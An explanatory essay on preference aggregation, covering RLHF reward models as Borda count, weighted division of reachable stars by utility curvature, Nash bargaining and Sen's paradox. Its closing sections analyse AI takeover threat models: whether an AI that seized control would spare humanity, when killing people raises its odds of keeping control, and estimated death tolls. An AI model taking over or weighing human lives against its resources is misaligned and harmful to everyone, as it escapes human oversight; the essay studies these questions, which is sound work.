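Many people also prefer the results of multiplying utilities to the results of adding them. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people in the United States to choose the best compromise among three health proposals affecting three equal groups. One proposal might save the groups $1, $101 and $101 per medical visit, and another $51 each. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153, and the second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201. Where the two formulas disagreed, participants chose the proposal with the larger product in 116 to 165 of 216 responses, depending on which charts they saw, and the one with the larger sum in 24 to 38.

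This is good evidence that people dislike lopsided compromises, but weaker evidence that they reject adding utilities. The quantities were dollars, minutes, days and years of life, and the first $50 someone saves may matter more to them than the next $50. Adding people's actual utilities might then favour the even proposal too. Multiplying amounts gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms, so a participant who favours the product could be adding utilities and assuming that extra dollars lose value quickly.

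### Models trained on pooled comparisons

Developers already combine many people's preferences when they train language models, usually without choosing a scale explicitly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. Developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The standard formula for the chance that answer y beats answer z is

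P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))),

where r is the score. With only one score per answer, disagreement between raters looks like noise around a shared opinion.

In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when raters really disagree, this procedure ranks answers by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof and traces the mathematics to Zermelo. At the best fit, the formula's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the actual one, which is the answer's Borda score. A higher r always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by r gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer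 any score.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time, so its Borda score is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so it scores 0.7 and wins. The minority gets its first choice because the majority ranks B second. But if the developers had included four slightly different wordings of A instead of one, each would score 0.54 and B only 0.52, assuming each wording beats another half the time. The majority would then get its first choice, although nobody's preferences had changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone must decide which answers count as similar.

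Real reward models can't score every answer independently, so they can violate even Harsanyi's second premise. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model with limited flexibility can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. This can happen because the model fits all the comparisons with the same few parameters, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous comparison wrong.

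A minority's influence also depends on how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two answers with almost equal support. If training maximises the score, the slightly larger group gets its answer every time. The same happens under Nash learning, an alternative that trains towards a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a majority of comparisons. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a model that chooses answers with the probabilities the formula predicts. In their setting, pooled RLHF has the same average effect as picking a random rater for each question and following that rater's choice. On a question with two answers, a 40% minority would get its way about 40% of the time instead of never.

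Random dictatorship would choose each group's favourite answer exactly in proportion to the group's size, but Kim and colleagues show that pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to implement it. For example, if half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every comparison is a tie and the favourites are A and C. If the halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every comparison is still a tie, but the favourites are B and C. Kim and colleagues propose a method that uses the comparisons to infer which group sizes are possible, then guarantees each group at least some representation in proportion to its size.

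Comparisons also lose information about how strongly people feel. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured this loss by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average a training method achieves in the worst case. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and used β for how reliably raters choose the answer they value more. At β = 10, a rater who values one answer 0.1 more than another picks it 73% of the time. If each person makes one comparison, no method can then guarantee more than about a fifth of the best average utility. Nash learning comes close to this limit for large β, while RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad. If training must also keep the model close to its original behaviour, RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially with β.

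Worst cases like these may be rare. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that random dictatorship does very badly when a small group cares intensely and a large majority weakly wants the opposite. If 1% of people care 1,000 times as much as the other 99%, the minority has about ten times as much total utility at stake but wins only 1% of the draws. This pattern did not arise in their data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Even so, pooled RLHF, random dictatorship and maximising the sum of utilities each left some of the 2,387 people who had rated chatbot answers worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

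Wojtowicz and colleagues then required that nobody fall below a set level of welfare. They proved that the best plan under this rule also maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with extra weight for the people who need protection. In the chatbot data, protecting a small number of people lowered average welfare, and raising the minimum lowered it further. The scale came from the raters' choices. Raters who chose more consistently got larger utilities, so a hesitant rater who cared just as much would have counted for less.

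Better data could help people whose views the training misses. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to reveal the mix of preferences in the population, while one is not. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed predicting a range of scores for each answer. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this preserves disagreement that a single score averages away. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied training in which AI systems stand in for human raters and predict some people's preferences badly. When the researchers gave priority to a chosen group and to poorly represented individuals, replacing 20% of the AI labels with human ones closed 75–86% of the average gap between training on AI labels alone and training on people's true preferences. According to *What Do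 People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), developers had not yet applied this kind of work to widely available models.

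## Working out what share a small weight brings

Once an AI has a common scale and a weight for everyone, it can divide up resources. How much each person gets depends heavily on their curvature, meaning how fast extra resources lose value to them. In Ann and Ben's case, curvature determined whether Ben got half the plot or none of it. There is a formula for the cases in between.

### The formula

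Suppose an AI has R stars to divide among n people, and each person cares only about how many stars the AI uses as they would wish. Person i has weight wᵢ and gets xᵢ stars. The AI looks for the division that maximises

w₁u(x₁) + w₂u(x₂) + … + wₙu(xₙ),

where the x's add up to R.

Marginal utility is how much one more star adds to a person's utility. We assume it equals x^(−η) for someone with x stars, where η is the curvature. If η is 1, doubling a person's stars halves the value of the next one. If η is 2, doubling them cuts it to a quarter. If η is 0, every star is worth the same. The utility function is then the logarithm of x when η is 1, and x^(1−η)/(1−η) otherwise.

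One more star for person i adds wᵢxᵢ^(−η) to the AI's total, which is the person's weight times their marginal utility. If this number is higher for Ann than for Ben, the AI can raise the total by moving a star from Ben to Ann. The move also brings the two numbers closer together, because Ann's next star is now worth less to her and Ben's is worth more to him. The AI runs out of useful moves when the number is the same for everybody. Call it λ:

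wᵢxᵢ^(−η) = λ.

Rearranging gives xᵢ^η = wᵢ/λ, and so xᵢ = (wᵢ/λ)^(1/η). Since λ is the same for everyone, each person's stars are proportional to wᵢ^(1/η). The shares have to add up to R, so

xᵢ = R × wᵢ^(1/η) / (w₁^(1/η) + … + wₙ^(1/η)).

With weights of 0.7 for Ann and 0.3 for Ben, Ben gets 30% when η is 1. When η is 2, the formula uses the square roots of the weights, and he gets 40%. When η is 0.5, it uses their squares, and he gets 16%.

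The formula also slightly corrects the earlier example. Someone who values half the plot at 0.8 of the whole has an η of about 0.68. If the AI could have put the boundary anywhere, it would have given Ben 22% of the land. It chose an even split only because the other two options gave him all of it or none.

### How many stars there are to divide

Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an online encyclopedia entry, estimates that probes from Earth could reach about 4 × 10²⁰ stars. They could not reach more because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away too fast for anything to catch them. This agrees with *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which calculates that probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 4.1 billion bright galaxies, or roughly 4 × 10²⁰ stars at 100 billion stars per galaxy.

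Slower probes would reach far fewer galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated 762 million at 80% of light speed and 116 million at 50%. A signal sent today at light speed could reach 20 billion galaxies, which is the upper limit. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimated that these galaxies contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, and *A Map of the Universe* gives a figure of about 2 × 10²¹. Ord also calculated that about three galaxies become unreachable every year, so a short delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the total.

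Dividing 4 × 10²⁰ stars equally among eight billion people gives each person 5 × 10¹⁰ stars, or about a fifth of the Milky Way. The earlier figure of two and a half galaxies each was higher because it included everything that light could reach. If probes could travel at only half the speed of light, an equal share would be about 1.5 billion stars. The number of stars doesn't affect the fractions in the formula, since R multiplies everyone's share alike.

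### What a trillionth of the weight brings

When everyone has the same weight and curvature, the shares are equal for any η above 0. When the weights differ, the shares depend heavily on the curvature. The last column of this table shows what someone with a weight of 10⁻¹², or one trillionth, gets against a single rival with a weight of 1.

| η | Value of the next star after a doubling | Stars each, with eight billion equal weights | Stars for a weight of 10⁻¹² against a rival's 1 |
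|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Every division ties | 0 |
| 0.5 | Falls to 71% | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.0004 |
| 1 | Halves | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | Falls to a quarter | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁴ |

The AI gives the first person another star only if that star is worth at least a trillion times as much to them as to the rival. When η is 2, this remains true until they have a millionth as many stars as the rival, because a million squared is a trillion. When η is 1, they get a trillionth as many, and when η is 0.5, they get a trillionth of a trillionth. For the person to get one whole star, η must be at least about 0.58.

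If the average star has half the mass of the Sun, as Ord says, 0.0004 of a star is nearly 70 times the mass of the Earth. But the AI gives the person this much only because the formula makes the first bit of a resource almost infinitely valuable to someone who has none. If both people already had the equivalent of one star from elsewhere, the person with the small weight would get nothing at an η of 0.5, while the results for an η of 1 or 2 would hardly change.

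The share also depends on whether the rest of the weight belongs to one rival. Suppose eight billion people who all want different things share it equally. At an η of 1, the person with a trillionth still gets 4 × 10⁸ stars. At 0.5 they get about 3 million, far more than against one rival, because squaring the weights shrinks everyone else's claims too. At 2 they get about 4.5 billion, far fewer than against one rival, because taking square roots boosts everyone else's small weights as well as theirs.

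*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) describes a related pattern in cooperation between agents too far apart ever to meet. Two kinds of agent can each spend resources on their own goals or on the other kind's. The less likely each kind thinks it is that the other exists, the less they gain from cooperating. The gains fall roughly with the square of that probability when utility is the square root of resources (η = 0.5), and more slowly when utility is logarithmic.

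### When every star is worth the same

The formula doesn't work when η is 0, because it would divide by zero, but the argument about moving stars still does. Each extra star for person i adds wᵢ to the total, however many they already have, so the AI keeps moving stars until the person with the largest weight has everything. Someone with a weight of 0.4999 gets nothing if the other person has 0.5001, just as Ben got nothing with 0.3 against 0.7.

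If the curvature, η, is 0 and all eight billion weights are exactly equal, the AI is indifferent between dividing the stars evenly and giving them all to one person. The slightest error in anyone's scale would then determine who gets the stars. A curvature just above 0 is hardly safer. At an η of 0.01, someone with 10% more weight than their neighbour gets 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, times as many stars.

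Whether real people's wishes are like this depends on what they want the stars for. Someone who wants a comfortable home has little use for a second galaxy, while someone who wants as many happy people as possible may value the billionth galaxy as much as the first. Nobody has tested people's preferences over twenty orders of magnitude, and the assumption that η is constant over that range is probably the weakest part of the formula.

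### Limited wants and different curvatures

A winner can take everything only if they always have a use for more. Suppose the rival values each of the first 10²⁰ stars equally and has no use for any beyond that. The other 3 × 10²⁰ then go to the person with a trillionth of the weight.

A gradual limit can help that person even more. Suppose both people's utility is 1 − e^(−x/k), which rises quickly at first and then levels off, with k equal to 100 billion stars, about a galaxy's worth. Setting their weighted marginal utilities equal gives the rival k × ln(10¹²) more stars than the other person, or about 28 galaxies' worth. There are four billion galaxies' worth to share, so they split the universe almost evenly. Once the rival has a few dozen galaxies, another star would add so little to their utility that giving it to the other person increases the weighted total more, even at a trillionth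 of the weight.

When curvatures differ, the person with the lower η tends to get nearly everything. Suppose Ann's η is 1, Ben's is 0.5, their weights are equal, and they would value another star equally if each had just one. The AI gives Ann the square root of Ben's number of stars, so she gets 2 × 10¹⁰ and he gets almost all of the 4 × 10²⁰ stars. If Ben's η were 0, Ann would get a single star, however large the universe was.

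These results depend on the curvatures and on the point at which Ann and Ben, holding equal numbers of stars, value another star equally. If that point were 100 billion stars each instead of one, Ann would get about 6 × 10¹⁵ stars, roughly 300,000 times as many as before.

Adding even a tiny linear term to the rival's utility can greatly reduce the other person's share. In the table, the person with a trillionth of the weight got 4 × 10⁸ stars when both utilities were logarithmic. If the rival's utility is instead ln(x) + 10⁻¹⁵x, that person gets only about 1,000. The linear term would be impossible to notice in someone with a few stars, let alone someone living on Earth. But it adds the same amount for every star, while the logarithmic term adds less and less, so once the rival has most of the universe, the linear term accounts for nearly all they gain from another star.

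### The Nash bargaining rule

An AI doesn't have to add utilities. The mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule in 1950 for parties who need to reach an agreement. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. If dᵢ is party i's utility at that point, the rule picks the outcome with the highest product of gains,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ),

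among outcomes that leave nobody worse off than if the talks had failed. In the weighted form, the AI raises each party's gain to the power of that party's weight before multiplying, and the weights add up to 1.

The rule doesn't need a common scale. Multiplying one party's utilities by 1,000 multiplies the product by the same factor for every outcome, so the best outcome stays the best. If everyone could gain something at once, the rule also gives every party some gain, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

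Now suppose that every star is worth the same to everyone, and measure utility in stars. Maximising the weighted product is then the same as maximising

w₁ln(x₁ − d₁) + … + wₙln(xₙ − dₙ).

This is the weighted sum for an η of 1, applied to gains over the disagreement point. The solution is therefore

xᵢ = dᵢ + wᵢ(R − d₁ − … − dₙ).

Each party keeps what it would have had without an agreement and gets a share of the surplus equal to its weight. If failing to agree would leave everyone with nothing, a party with a weight of 10⁻¹² gets 4 × 10⁸ stars, whereas it got none under the weighted sum.

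But the small party's share depends heavily on the disagreement point. If the rival could take 3 × 10²⁰ stars without an agreement and the small party could take none, the small party would get a trillionth of the remaining 10²⁰, or 10⁸ stars. If the rival could take everything, there would be no surplus and the small party would get nothing. If the disagreement point were an equal division, everyone would keep their equal share and the weights would make no difference.

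The Nash rule also rewards threats. Two parties with equal weights and disagreement utilities of zero would divide 100 stars evenly. But if one could credibly threaten to destroy 20 stars that the other already owned, the other's disagreement utility would fall to −20, and the party making the threat would get 60 stars to the other's 40. Treutlein shows that when parties choose threats to improve their bargaining positions, someone can end up worse off than if everyone had just pursued their own goals. Anyone using the Nash rule to protect people with tiny weights therefore has to decide which disagreement outcomes to count.

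Treutlein nevertheless favours the rule over its main rival, partly because several different arguments lead to it. One is that the rule is stable, since if some parties' results are fixed and the rest renegotiate among themselves, they arrive at the same results as before. Another is that when parties take turns making offers, with a small risk at each step that the talks collapse, the outcome approaches Nash's as that risk shrinks. These are good reasons for parties who can walk away, but they matter less to a designer who has already decided to serve everyone.

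### Comparing the sum, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky

That rival is the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, published in 1975. It works out the most each party could gain without making anyone worse off than with no agreement. It then gives every party the same fraction of its own maximum, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

Peitler and Schlag compare the three rules in an example with two people, which can be read as dividing one unit of a resource. The first person values every part of it equally, so their utility is 1 − a, where a is the amount the second person gets. The second person's utility is a^(2/5), so η is 0.6. Each gets a utility of 0 if they fail to agree and would get 1 from having everything. Working out the three solutions gives these results.

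| Rule | Second person's part of the resource | First person's utility | Second person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 22% | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Nash | 29% | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 35% | 0.65 | 0.65 |

If we maximize the sum, the second person receives resources only until the next unit would help the first person more. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the second person receives more, up to the point where both are equally satisfied. The Nash solution falls between the two.

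Peitler and Schlag prefer the sum because neither bargaining rule fits expected-utility reasoning. If there is a single prize that the two people can't divide, both bargaining rules favour a coin toss over giving the prize to either person. An expected-utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes.

Treutlein objects to choosing a compromise by maximising a sum of scaled utilities, because this can leave someone worse off than no deal would. In one of Treutlein's examples, a richer party has 10 units of a resource and a poorer party has 5. They are in two places that can't affect each other, but both care about what happens in each. The richer party values every unit spent on its goals equally. The poorer party's utility from each place is the square root of twice the amount spent on its goals there. If each party spends everything on its own goals, the poorer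 one's utility is √10, or about 3.2. Maximising the plain sum would put half a unit towards the poorer party's goals in each place, and its utility would fall to 2, so it would do better to refuse.

Peitler and Schlag avoid this by first removing every outcome that leaves someone worse off than disagreement would, and then adding up the utilities. No one loses by taking part in their version, but a party can still gain nothing.

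Treutlein also points out that any outcome that can't be improved for one party without hurting another maximises a weighted sum of utilities for some choice of weights. In the table's example, an AI maximising such a sum would reach the Nash division if the second person had about 18% more weight than the first, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky division if they had about 32% more. The parties could therefore bargain first and then build an AI that maximises the resulting sum. This doesn't work when every unit is worth the same to both parties, because the weights that allow Nash's division then make every other division just as good.

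### A share of the stars and a share of the value

In the last example, the Nash rule gives the poorer party more utility from fewer resources. Each party spends about 1.85 units on the poorer party's goals, so the total spent on them falls from 5 units to 3.7. The poorer party's utility still rises from 3.2 to about 3.8, because it benefits more from a little spending in each place than from a lot in one. Similarly, an AI that could put the boundary anywhere on Ann and Ben's plot would give Ben only 22% of the land, but he would get 62% of the satisfaction that having all of it would bring him.

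The utility that a small share brings can depend enormously on how someone values additional stars. Someone with 4 × 10⁸ of the 4 × 10²⁰ stars has a trillionth of the resources. If every star is worth the same to them, they get a trillionth of the utility of having everything. If their utility is logarithmic, they get 42% of the utility they would gain by going from one star to all of them. An equal share of 5 × 10¹⁰ stars, 125 times as many, would raise this only to 52%.

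Logarithmic utility has no lowest value, so these percentages depend on the starting point. If the starting point were a billionth of a star instead of a whole one, 4 × 10⁸ stars would be 59% of the way, in utility, to having everything.

Curvature therefore affects both how many stars a person with a tiny weight gets and how much those stars are worth to them. With a trillionth of the weight and an η of 2, they get a millionth of the stars. But at that curvature, going from one star to two brings half of all the utility they could gain beyond the first star, so a millionth of the stars gives them nearly all of that utility. With an η of 0.5, they get a trillionth of a trillionth of the stars and a trillionth of the utility they would get from having them all.

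## Checking for wishes that cost everyone else almost nothing

In the version of the story where the orchard covers the whole plot, Ben has 30% of the weight and none of the land, but he could still get a bench in the corner. A bench that takes up 1% of the plot makes the outcome 0.01 worse for Ann, which lowers the AI's total by 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. It also raises the total by 0.3 times the bench's value to Ben. The AI therefore adds the bench if Ben values it at more than about 0.023, on the scale where a pitch covering the whole plot is worth 1.

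The same comparison settles any question with only two answers. Suppose person i gains b from one answer and other people lose something by it. The AI chooses that answer if

wᵢb > C,

where C is the sum of the other people's losses, each multiplied by that person's weight. If nobody else minds, C is zero and any weight above zero is enough. If somebody does mind, the weight limits how much the wish can cost them. With a trillionth of Ann's weight, Ben could have his bench only if it took up less than a trillionth of the plot, even if it meant as much to him as a full pitch. On 1,000 square metres, that is a square narrower than a human hair. But if no tree will grow in one of the corners, he can have a bench there however small his weight is.

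### Private matters

Many wishes take nothing from other people because they concern only the person who has them. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) gave the examples of preferring pink walls to white ones and choosing whether to sleep on one's back or one's belly. He described the liberal argument that society should let people decide such things for themselves, even if most of the community would prefer something else.

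*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), a set of slides on Sen's paper, states the condition formally. Each person must be decisive over at least one pair of options, x and y. If they prefer x to y, society must too, and likewise if they prefer y to x. The condition doesn't depend on weights, so it protects someone with a trillionth of the weight as fully as anyone else.

A weighted sum gives no such guarantee, because whether one person gets her wish can depend on how many others object, however slightly. Suppose everyone has equal weight and pink bedroom walls are worth 1 to Ann. A hundred neighbours who each mind by 0.001 can't stop her, but eight billion people who each mind by a billionth can, just as they could overrule Dave about his knuckles.

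Sen proved that guaranteeing people the freedom to decide personal matters, such as the color of their own walls, can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences. Suppose there is one tin of pink paint, enough for Ann's bedroom or Ben's. Ann thinks pink is bad for people, and worse for Ben than for her, so she would most like the tin to stay shut and would least like Ben's room painted. Ben thinks pink is good for people, and best of all for Ann, so he would most like her room painted and would least like the tin to stay shut. If Ann decides about her own walls, leaving the tin shut beats painting her room. If Ben decides about his, painting his room beats leaving the tin shut. But both prefer painting Ann's room to painting Ben's, so every option loses to another and there is no best choice.

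A weighted sum always has a best choice and follows every unanimous preference, so it must sometimes overrule people about their own private matters. Defining freedom differently may not help. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, List (2004) argued that the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom runs into a version of the same paradox because its form is so close to that of Sen's account.

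The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed settling each person's own experience separately, by bargaining twice. Let u(x, z, y) be Ann's utility when she experiences x, other people experience z, and y is everything that nobody can observe directly. The first round replaces this with

the maximum of u(x, z′, y) over every possible z′.

Ann rates each outcome as though other people's experiences were exactly as she would like them, and everyone else does the same. Kosoy calls this "denosing", since it removes nosy preferences. The billions who want Dave to stop cracking his knuckles now give the same rating to a world where he cracks them and a world where he doesn't, so his own wish decides whether he does.

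The second round brings back everyone's real preferences and uses the first result as the disagreement point, so nobody can end up worse off than the first round left them. In the tin of paint example, the first round selects Ben's room for painting, because Ann's nosy objection no longer counts. In the second round, both would rather paint Ann's. If each values their middle option halfway between their best and worst, the Nash rule selects her room. Ann doesn't like pink walls, but she accepts them to keep Ben's white. Under this procedure, people start with control over their own lives and can trade it.

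The proposal has gaps. A commenter described someone who wants to experience a perfect simulation of another person suffering. The simulated victim is part of the first person's experience, so the first round allows the simulation, and the real person being simulated has to bargain from there. Kosoy hoped that a better mathematical theory would exclude such cases but hadn't worked one out. Kosoy also conceded that people could fill their private worlds with newly created, low-status people to lord over. They would have no say, because only people alive when the AI starts take part in the bargaining.

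### A trillionth of an AI's concern

The largest dispute about wishes that take almost nothing from everyone else is over human survival. If an AI with its own goals took control of the world and cared at most slightly about people's welfare, would that be enough for it to keep them alive?

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Most of that gain would come from saving time, since keeping Earth habitable might slow the AI's expansion by about a month. Because the gain is so small, Christiano argued, even a very weak preference about people would determine what happened to them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

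Christiano also thought that an AI might well have such a preference. In an exchange with Soares, he used "kindness" to mean a willingness to use a few resources to help existing weak agents get what they want. Humans are the only intelligent minds we have been able to study, and he estimated that they devote more than a millionth of their resources to this. An AI with equally messy values would have many separate chances of ending up devoting a trillionth, and training would hardly penalise so small a use of resources. Developers also train AIs to imitate people and to appear kind. Christiano still thought that a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, mainly through conflict or because the AI wanted something else from them.

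Yudkowsky argued that an AI could refuse to spare Earth even if doing so took almost none of its resources. Earth intercepts 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he doesn't. Commenters replied that he has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times as much, so it would have been right to expect him to give something to somebody. One suggested imagining instead that Arnault seizes a company that earned its founder $77 a year and builds it into a fortune, and the founder then asks him for $77 a year to live on. That request is harder to refuse. It is also more limited, since there is only one founder, just as there is only one Earth, while giving $77 to everyone alive would cost over $600 billion. The counterargument was that an AI could find countless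 other deserving causes, including its own predecessors, and would have no particular reason to choose humanity.

Yudkowsky later explained that he was attacking only the claim that an AI would spare Earth because the solar system is so big, and the analogy works against that claim. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point with smaller numbers. An AI that doesn't care about people at all won't preserve them, however little energy that takes. A person needs about 100 watts to live, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is trivial for anything that can harvest stars. Similarly, most people don't keep a pile of 41 stones at home or feed the nearest anthill, though they could easily do either.

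### The threshold

Let ε be the part of the AI's utility that depends on people, and let its utility be

(1 − ε)E + εH,

where E is the fraction of the available resources that it spends on its other goals. H is 1 if people survive and 0 if they don't. Letting them die gives the AI 1 − ε. Keeping them alive at a cost of c gives it (1 − ε)(1 − c) + ε. The second number is larger when ε > (1 − ε)c, which for numbers this small just means that ε is greater than c.

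The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so 800 gigawatts is 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the total. The loss from a month's delay is harder to estimate, because the AI loses distant galaxies rather than sunlight. Ord calculated that the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, and the delay figures in this table are based on that rate.

| What the AI gives up | Smallest ε that pays for it | Is ε = 10⁻¹² enough? |
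|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight, as a fraction of the Sun's output | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | No, 450 times too small |
| 100 watts each for eight billion people, as a fraction of the Sun's output | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Yes, nearly 500 times over |
| A year of expansion, as a fraction of the reachable universe | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | No, 200 times too small |
| A month of expansion | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | No, 17 times too small |
| A day of expansion | 5.5 × 10⁻¹³ | Yes, nearly twice over |

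A trillionth of the Sun's output would be enough to keep everyone alive. It comes to about 48 kilowatts per person, roughly twenty times what humanity uses now. Each person needs about 100 watts from food, and even if crops turned only 1% of the light into food, growing it would take just 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output. But a trillionth is less than the sunlight Earth receives now, so Earth would freeze and people would have to live in some kind of shelter.

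The real price of sparing Earth is probably above 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If Anyone Builds It points out that solar collectors nearer the Sun than Earth orbit faster than Earth does, so a gap that kept pace with Earth would take effort to arrange. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation, which would cook the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. (The same page gives Earth's part of the sunlight as 0.0000045%, which is a hundred times too high, although its other figure, one part in 2.2 billion, is right.)

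In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt reached similar estimates by thinking mainly about delay. He estimated that preserving Earth would probably reduce the AI's eventual resources by less than a billionth, and that keeping people only as digital copies of their brains would reduce them by around a trillionth. Christiano likewise thought that nobody would need to die if the AI gave up a billionth of its resources, but that if it gave up only a trillionth, whether people survived might depend on whether being stored and later run as a simulation counts as survival.

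The table depends on what the AI counts as the total. If it measures its success over all 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars, Earth's sunlight is only about 10⁻³⁰ of what it could have, and a trillionth is easily enough to cover that. Almost all of the loss then comes from delay, and a trillionth covers about two days of it. Yudkowsky's sunlight figure is therefore the wrong one to argue about if the AI is patient and ambitious enough to want other galaxies.

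It also matters that H reaches 1 once people survive, because a little energy is then enough to achieve most of the term's value. If H kept rising in proportion to the energy spent on people, a term with a trillionth of the weight would get nothing, just as Ben got nothing when the second half of the plot was worth as much as the first.

### Caring a little in absolute terms

One of Greenblatt's readers objected that caring slightly about something needn't mean spending a slight share of resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys the peach every time, rather than buying the apple 1% of the time. An AI might mildly prefer a world with people in it but want an extra galaxy much more, so it might not give up even a billionth of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, which is 20 galaxies.

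Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of whatever it turned out to have. That kind of concern is coherent, and the formula above assumes it. But an AI could instead be willing to give up a fixed number of stars for people, and then the fraction it would give up shrinks as the universe it can reach gets bigger.

Another comment on Redwood Research's notes describes an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. It would lose 8 billion units by killing everyone, far more than the solar system is worth to it, and the commenter thought such an AI would slow its expansion to save them. But 8 billion units is the value of only 8 million stars. At Ord's rate, with 4 × 10²⁰ stars to lose, the AI would lose about 2,500 stars for each second of delay, so it would wait less than an hour.

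### Delay, danger and rivals

So far the only loss counted from waiting has been the galaxies that move out of reach. An impatient AI would lose more. If it valued each year's delay at a loss of 3%, giving up a trillionth of its utility would allow a delay of about a millisecond. Greenblatt's notes mention an AI that would give up more than a millionth of everything to avoid a month's delay, which any discount rate above about 0.0012% a year would imply. He added that an impatient AI has less to gain from a long struggle for power and more reason to make a deal with people, so impatience might also make a takeover less likely.

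Sparing people can also require a larger sacrifice from the AI if they threaten its control. Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had built one superintelligence might build a second, and that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Suppose that killing everyone raises the AI's chance of keeping control by one in a billion, and that the AI would lose everything it values if it lost control. Killing them is then worth 10⁻⁹ to the AI, a thousand times more than it would sacrifice for them at an ε of 10⁻¹².

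Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. For an AI that gives people a trillionth of its concern, the chance would have to fall to about one in a trillion, unless the trouble would be mild. That seems achievable once the AI is secure. Another commenter pointed out that several superintelligent guards per person wouldn't use much energy compared with what the person needs to live. A risk that low is less plausible during the takeover, when the AI is weaker and people can still stop it. Greenblatt agreed that a very small concern for people probably wouldn't save many of them at that stage.

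If AIs are competing with each other, one that pauses even briefly to protect people could lose a large fraction of its future resources. Going two days faster hardly changes what the AIs get in total, but it might win one of them a much larger share. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The AIs could avoid it by agreeing to slow down together, and each would gain from not fighting, but they would have to trust each other early enough.

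Greenblatt estimated about an 85% chance that an AI which had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. If it did, he thought there was a 20% chance that its industrial expansion would kill them anyway, because of impatience, racing or failure to act on such a small priority. That leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and works. After adding the other ways people could die, he estimated a 25% chance of extinction given a takeover, with about half of all living people dying on average. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thought the outcome was more likely to be either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back, so an AI could hardly kill them by accident while building factories.

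The 85% includes motives that come from outside the AI. Aliens, or distant civilisations that could somehow bargain with it, might reward it for keeping people alive. One reader gave the AI at most a 10–15% chance of caring even a little, and attributed most of that to trade with aliens and only about 1 percentage point to preferences from training. These are all guesses based on little more than intuition about minds that nobody has built.

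### What the concern is aimed at

Soares accepted much of the arithmetic. He agreed that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way. He objected to the condition "in precisely the right way". The formula sets H to 1 when people survive and do well, but an AI that cares about something like people, or something like their preferences, will maximise that instead.

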